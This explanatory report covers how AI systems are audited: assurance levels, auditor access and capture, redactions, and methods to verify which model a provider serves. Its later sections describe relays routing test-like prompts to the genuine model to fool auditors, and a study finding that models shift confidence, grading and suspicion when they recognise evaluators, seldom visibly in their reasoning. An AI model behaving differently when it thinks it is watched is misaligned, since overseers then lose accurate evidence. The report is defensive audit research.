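Readers cannot tell how much an auditor took on trust just from knowing that a company was audited. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

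| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes; it is the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | More about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
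| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the relevant systems and processes | More about the whole company, with greater confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | Examines the company closely enough to detect serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

AAL-1 is the recommended baseline for frontier AI generally. Depending on the level and scope of the audit, the auditor may need the model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company divides its computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff.

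An auditor working at something like AAL-1 might test the lender's scoring model and accept the lender's statement that it has no other. At AAL-2, the auditor would also compare that statement with the log and with what staff say. Ruling out deception is much harder, because the auditor would have to show that no hidden model or second set of records exists.

METR's assessment resembles AAL-2 in its use of private information, but it focused on one question rather than the whole company. An accurate label would need to include the scope as well as the level.

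Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. For instance, an auditor who approved the lender's threshold of 600 for model 3.2 should say that the finding expires when the lender installs model 3.3.

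### What internal auditors can see

Companies can also give deep access to their own audit departments. An internal audit department reports directly to the board and, in principle, may see anything in the company. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort the information it might use into four kinds:

| Kind | Examples at an AI company | Example at the lender |
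|---|---|---|
| Structural | Governance frameworks, safety policies, organisation charts | A rule that only the risk manager may change the threshold |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation, designs of controls | The steps for requesting and approving a change |
| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, results of internal tests | An engineer's account of the last change |
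| Technical | Model evaluations, logs, code, monitoring systems | The settings history, with the name of whoever made each change |

Structural and procedural information mostly describes what should happen, while operational and technical information is closer to what did happen. An auditor needs some of each, because many faults are differences between the two. For example, if the settings history shows that a branch manager lowered the threshold, the auditor needs to know the rule to recognise a violation.

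Gomez and colleagues also compare audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and last longer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a company that ran model audits once a year would release about three models between audits.

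They found little evidence that outside assessments covered AI companies' governance and organisational controls. Internal auditors could help examine these while exposing fewer secrets, though outsiders tend to trust their findings less.

### Secrets, security and privacy

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

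Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

The usual reply is to have the auditor examine the information at the company instead of sending it out. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly, although the auditor would then have to check the summariser. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers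 they hire to break into their systems.

Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. This protects the company's secrets better than sending files to METR. It could also let the company observe what the evaluators look at, so the evaluators should do their analysis and discuss their conclusions somewhere else.

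Privacy is easier to protect in many audits. An auditor comparing refusals by age can run the calculation on the lender's computers and take away only the totals. Tracing a single refusal requires the applicant's details, but the lender can replace the name with a pseudonym.

### Access to people as well as documents

A company can overwhelm an auditor without hiding anything. Chiodo told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because they cannot get anything done. An auditor who read 200 documents every working day would need about 20 years to read them all.

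Chiodo's remedy is to give auditors access to people. An engineer can quickly tell an auditor which documents explain the choice of target variable, and the auditor can then read those closely. The engineer might also steer the auditor away from a relevant document, so it is sensible to ask several people separately and select some documents at random.

Chiodo also wants the audit team to include someone with matching expertise for each role in the development team, since otherwise nobody can check that role's work. This would be expensive for a small audit, but a lender's auditor could hire a specialist for a day or two to examine a part that nobody on the team understands.

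Long publications can create the same problem for the public. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). This is a good argument for letting outsiders choose what to examine.

### Should auditors work inside the company?

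In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement regardless of what other companies did.

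Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo expects that auditors will go to staff drinks on Fridays, make friends with the staff and then find it harder to criticise them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is already too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

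Gyges's more serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. The comparison with banks is weakest here, because a bank cannot dismiss a supervisor whose findings it dislikes, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it access and tokens for its work. The independence of another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is harder to judge. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A firm with a joint project of that size may hesitate to publish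 findings that could end it. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for evaluators' access and reporting, or settled how evaluators should be funded.

METR does not appear to have been captured, since its first results were less reassuring than Anthropic's public report. But METR gained employee-like access only in October, and friendships take longer than that to form. Companies and auditors could reduce the danger of capture by rotating the people on site and having colleagues who have never worked there review the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

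A law could deal with the problem of authority. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five proposed principles for legislation in November. If the law guaranteed access and someone other than the company chose the evaluators, the comparison with banking would be much stronger.

### Who decides what the public may read?

Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators may publish their findings, but Anthropic may remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. It may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to make redactions has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter, not a technical one.

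Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then learn from it, and outside scientists could reach their own conclusions. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that companies will need to protect some intellectual property.

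METR could not meet that standard six weeks later. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where redactions mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it warned, in a passage Brinsa quotes, that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

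The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company is. Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a stricter condition than the later assessment faced, yet it removed nothing. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal report. The later assessment used far more private data, so it contained more that the company wanted to keep secret.

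Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to competitors. But the company is judging its own claim. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice left that judgement to an authority or court. Similarly, a regulator could read the full AI audit report and rule on each redaction. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Each redaction could also have an expiry date, since a training method that is valuable in 2026 may be common knowledge two years later.

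## How can an auditor tell that the audited system is the one in use?

Even a thorough audit can fail to describe the system customers use. The provider may serve customers a different model from the one it showed the auditor, the model may behave differently during a test, or the provider may change the system after the audit.

For the loan-scoring model, the first possibility is easy to check. The model always gives the same inputs the same score, so the auditor can take a few hundred real decisions from the log, run their inputs through the audited copy and compare the scores. A language model usually words its answers differently each time, and it often runs on computers the auditor never sees. The auditor therefore has to compare many answers statistically or ask for technical proof of what ran.

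### Comparing answers statistically

A company that sells access to a language model can save money by quietly answering with a smaller model or by quantising the original, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Quantising can change the model's answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for such changes that needs only text:

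1. The auditor chooses 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service.
2. Software measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. It calculates the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. It shuffles the answers between the sets many times to find out how large a distance chance would produce.

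The distance is:

distance = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the service's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 positions on average, two of the service's answers match at 14, and a trusted answer and a service answer match at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both sets of answers came from the same model with the same settings, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. In simulations, the test detected quantised and watermarked models a median of 77.4 percent of the time.

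In summer 2024 the team tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one of four Llama models offered by one of nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while all of Azure's and Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A failed test does not prove substitution, because a hidden system prompt or a different randomness setting also changes the answers. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried the test on genuine models with ordinary variations like these, and it raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. Their own method asks for obscure numerical facts. It uses questions that the genuine model reliably answers the same way each time, sometimes wrongly, and that other models seldom answer that way. This method raised no false alarms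 in the same trials and caught all 60 substitutions.

They then audited relays, which are resellers that pass users' requests on to other companies' models. Of 28 endpoints on six platforms, seven gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model, and six of these were sold as Claude. Claude is expensive, so substitution would be profitable, but the test cannot show that this was the cause.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 187 academic papers that had used unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through Google's own service, but the resellers' versions scored only about 37 percent. Some of the 187 papers may therefore report results for a model that the researchers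 never used.

### Substituting only some of the answers

A provider that sends only one request in ten to a cheaper model is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that two earlier tests never detected substitution at this rate with 200 requests when they were adjusted to tolerate the settings that honest providers choose.

Its own method looks for a few answers that are very improbable under the genuine model, the pattern that occasional substitution produces. A hidden prompt or changed setting instead makes all the answers somewhat more or less probable. The software corrects for this overall shift, then counts the answers that remain more than three standard deviations from the genuine model's expected value. With 200 requests, it detected 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In one of the other three, it never detected substitution by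 an older release of the same model, even with 400 requests. The auditor also needs a copy of the genuine model's weights, which rules out closed models such as GPT and Claude.

The choice of question matters as well. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the number of requests needed to catch a substitute is:

requests = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × *q*)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitute, ε is the share of requests that go to it, and *q* is the chance that one of its answers reveals the substitution. On one kind of question, 42 percent of answers from a 4-bit version of a very small model did so. If that version handled a tenth of requests, 72 requests would give a 95 percent chance of at least one revealing answer. On another kind of question, *q* was only 6 percent, too close to the false alarm rate to be useful.

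### Signed hashes and secure hardware

A signed hash identifies the model file that the auditor examined, but the auditor still has to trust that the provider's servers load that file.

Secure hardware can supply evidence about what the servers load. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor designed to keep out even the machine's operator. In a process called attestation, the hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the audited software. If the attested software also checks the hash of the model's weights, the auditor can confirm the weights too.

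Large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have gained protection only recently. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts data travelling to and from the main processor, but not data in its own memory or on the direct links between GPUs. Those links matter because the largest models need several GPUs. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts data in both places.

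Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protection reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 1 to 3 percent when they configured the software well, and by 30 to 40 percent with standard settings. A provider can therefore no longer plausibly object that attestation is too slow, although it may have to replace its older chips.

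The auditor still has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted a key from a chip. A provider could also attest one server and answer users from another, unless the user's encrypted connection ends inside the attested hardware. Attestation also does not show that the software works correctly. It would not have caught Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug, because the servers were running exactly the software that Anthropic had installed.

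### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that particular weights produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights, much as a hash does. It then sends a proof with each answer, which anyone can check without having the weights. If the proof reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

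Checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose a provider says that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third, *C*. If each has 4,096 rows and columns, the obvious method takes about 69 billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether:

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This check takes about 50 million multiplications. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number near two billion, as in one recent system, a wrong *C* has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate versions of this random check and apply them to every step of the calculation.

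In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) used a single GPU to prove that output came from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as generating the output, depending on the length and number of texts. Each proof of 4,096 tokens takes up about 135 megabytes and 19 seconds to check. Proving every chat message this way would be impractical, but proving a few hundred answers chosen by an auditor would be practical.

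Sable's proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Its most probable next token matches the ordinary model's only 86.3 percent of the time, so a provider would have to serve the whole-number version to its users. The proofs also reveal a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters. But by default each proof checks only one token, and FlashProve does not check how the provider randomly sampled tokens.

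*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a compromise that requires less computation than a full proof. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the calculation and reveals only those along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds. But a single spot check can miss a small change outside the revealed path.

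| Method | What it establishes | What the auditor must still trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | Whether the answers resemble the genuine model's | The reference copy, and that the provider did not recognise the test | Usually under a dollar per audit |
| Signed hash | That a file is the audited one | That the servers load it | Almost nothing |
| Attestation | Which software a machine loaded | The chip's manufacturer, and that requests reach that machine | 1 to 3 percent of speed on new GPUs |
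| Cryptographic proof | That committed weights produced an answer | The cryptography and the checking software | 41 to 50 times the computing time in Sable |

For most audits, combining attestation with occasional statistical tests probably gives the most assurance for the effort. The two methods have different weaknesses, and a provider would have to defeat both to deceive the auditor.

### Providers that recognise auditors

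A statistical comparison is useless if the provider knows which requests come from the auditor. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, warn that a relay could inspect each prompt and send anything resembling a test to the genuine model. Fang and colleagues add that the relay could choose the model based on the user's account or the time of the request. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions when their software detected a laboratory test.

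Auditors can make their tests harder for a provider to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls for prompts that a provider cannot distinguish from ordinary traffic. Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each version of a model, so a provider cannot rely on a list of old ones. An auditor should also use accounts that nobody can link to the audit. This need not be expensive, as Miao and colleagues' test takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Fang and colleagues accept that their method would still fail against a provider that recognised every question.

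The lender could spot test applications too, because invented applicants have no history at the credit agency. Replaying real decisions avoids this problem, since the lender made them before it knew which ones the auditor would choose. The log of these decisions must be protected against later editing, for example with a hash chain.

### Models that behave differently under test

The model may also behave differently when it is tested, even if the provider is honest. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when evaluators were testing it.

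*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, Transluce, August 2026) measured a related effect by varying who appeared to be asking. The experiment tested Claude with 280 identities, 70 from each of four groups: famous people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude received each person's email address and a short note with their name and job.

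There were four kinds of task. Claude predicted its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded an answer, or responded to a borderline harmful request. Each identity received about 100 items of each kind. The table shows how Claude's responses to famous people in AI differed from its responses to ordinary Americans:

| Measure | Average difference |
|---|---|
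| Confidence that it would act as it said | −1.4 percentage points |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard problem | −1.5 points |
| Grade out of 10 | −0.11 |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence in a dilemma | +4 points |
| How often it reasoned about a borderline request | +10 points |

On average, Claude refused famous people in AI about as often as ordinary users. Invented employees of the same organisations shifted its confidence and grades less than the famous people did, so both the employer and the name seem to matter. Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. In a follow-up with 24 models from six families, 22 expressed less confidence to Askell than to ordinary users,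 and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

An auditor would seldom learn of this from the model's written reasoning. In the main experiment, the reasoning mentioned a possible test in 1.5 percent of cases and showed recognition of the user in 0.84 percent. In the follow-up, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in 30 percent of its reasoning texts, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 percent.

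The experiment shows that a test run from an evaluator's own account may not match what customers get, but it does not discredit ordinary audits. The average shifts were small, and the team chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot study. Some more clear-cut tasks, such as judging whether a model had cheated, showed no effect. The experiment mostly measured how models tended to respond to fixed prompts, not how well they performed critical tasks.

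### Testing without being noticed

The simplest precaution is to run the same tests under the auditor's own identity and several ordinary ones, then compare the results. Clear instructions may also help. When Zhong and colleagues told a model to grade objectively, the difference between users narrowed but did not disappear. Three of four detailed marking guides removed it.

Krywko reports that Chiodo's remedy is to sample real use. Steinhardt objects that this finds problems only after they happen. The objection is strongest for rare and serious problems. If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation per million, an auditor would need to sample about three million conversations for a 95 percent chance of including such a case. If nobody has yet asked for that kind of help, no sample of past conversations will contain it, but a test can create the dangerous situation directly.

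An auditor can combine the two approaches by taking real requests, with the users' permission, and changing one detail. For example, a user's request to reset their own password could become a request to reset somebody else's. The model then receives a realistic conversation about a situation that has not yet occurred.

The company should not learn the questions either. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company cannot observe, and a promise from the company not to keep the auditor's questions or train on them. They also suggest adding canaries to the test, which are distinctive pieces of text that could later reveal whether a model had trained on it.

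### Audit findings that expire

An accurate audit finding can later become false. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reseller may pass their checks and switch models the next day. A finding can also become false without anyone editing the system. If interest rates rise, for example, a lender's model may receive applications from people unlike those in its training data.

Under the live certification that Brundage and colleagues propose, a finding lapses or loses status when one of its stated conditions fails. Suppose an auditor concludes that the lender's scores are equally accurate for applicants over and under 60. The finding could hold only while:

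- every log entry shows the hashes of model 3.2 and settings 17;
- people over 60 make up between 4 and 6 percent of applicants;
- the credit agency has not changed how it calculates any of the features; and
- less than a year has passed.

Software can check the first two conditions every day. Checking the third depends on the credit agency announcing its changes, so the lender should have to pass those announcements on to the auditor.

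The right frequency of checks depends on how fast each part can change. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for the fastest changes, reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and periodic examinations of slow-moving matters such as governance. For the lender, this could mean:

| Part | Continuous check | Event that triggers a review | Periodic check |
|---|---|---|---|
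| Business goal | None | A new type of loan | Yearly interviews |
| Target variable | None | A new definition of default | Yearly comparison with later payments |
| Training data | None | Retraining | None between retrainings |
| Features | Alerts for unusual values | A new data supplier | Yearly test of age and similar features |
| Model | Hash in every log entry | A new version | Yearly comparison of scores with defaults |
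| Threshold | Hash of the settings file | Any change | Yearly comparison with repayment records |
| Refusal letter | Automatic comparison of reasons with the model | New explanation software | Monthly reading of a sample |
| Human review | Share of scores overruled | New rules for staff | Yearly interviews and case files |
| Log | Count against the credit agency's bills | A gap in the entry numbers | Yearly replay of a sample |

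Continuous checks cannot detect every change quickly. If the lender makes 1,000 decisions a day and 5 percent concern people over 60, the daily approval rate for that group rests on 50 decisions. If the rate is usually 60 percent, chance alone can easily move it by 14 percentage points in either direction. A real fall to 55 percent would not be detectable in the daily figures but would be clear over 30 days, when chance variation is about 2.5 points.

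An auditor can also use model equality testing to monitor a language model for changes, as Gao and colleagues suggest, by comparing today's answers with earlier ones from the same service. Each test costs less than a dollar, so the auditor can afford to run one daily. But a daily test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year, so the auditor should set a lower rate or repeat the test before acting on an alarm.

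The hardest question is which changes should cancel a finding. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed answer for AI. A lender that retrained its model weekly would never have a valid audit if every update cancelled the finding, but it could keep an outdated finding for years if only the changes it considered important counted. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun the automated tests after each update and suspend the finding only if a result fell outside limits the auditor set in advance.

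Full audits are too expensive to repeat this often. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that audits at the highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A sensible arrangement is to do a deep audit occasionally and use it to set up cheap checks that run between audits.

The alerts should go directly to the auditor, because the company may prefer not to pass them on. The public also needs to know when a finding lapses. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker of each company's current audit conclusions, updated after important changes. Without one, an outdated claim can stay public for years, as it did in Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check.
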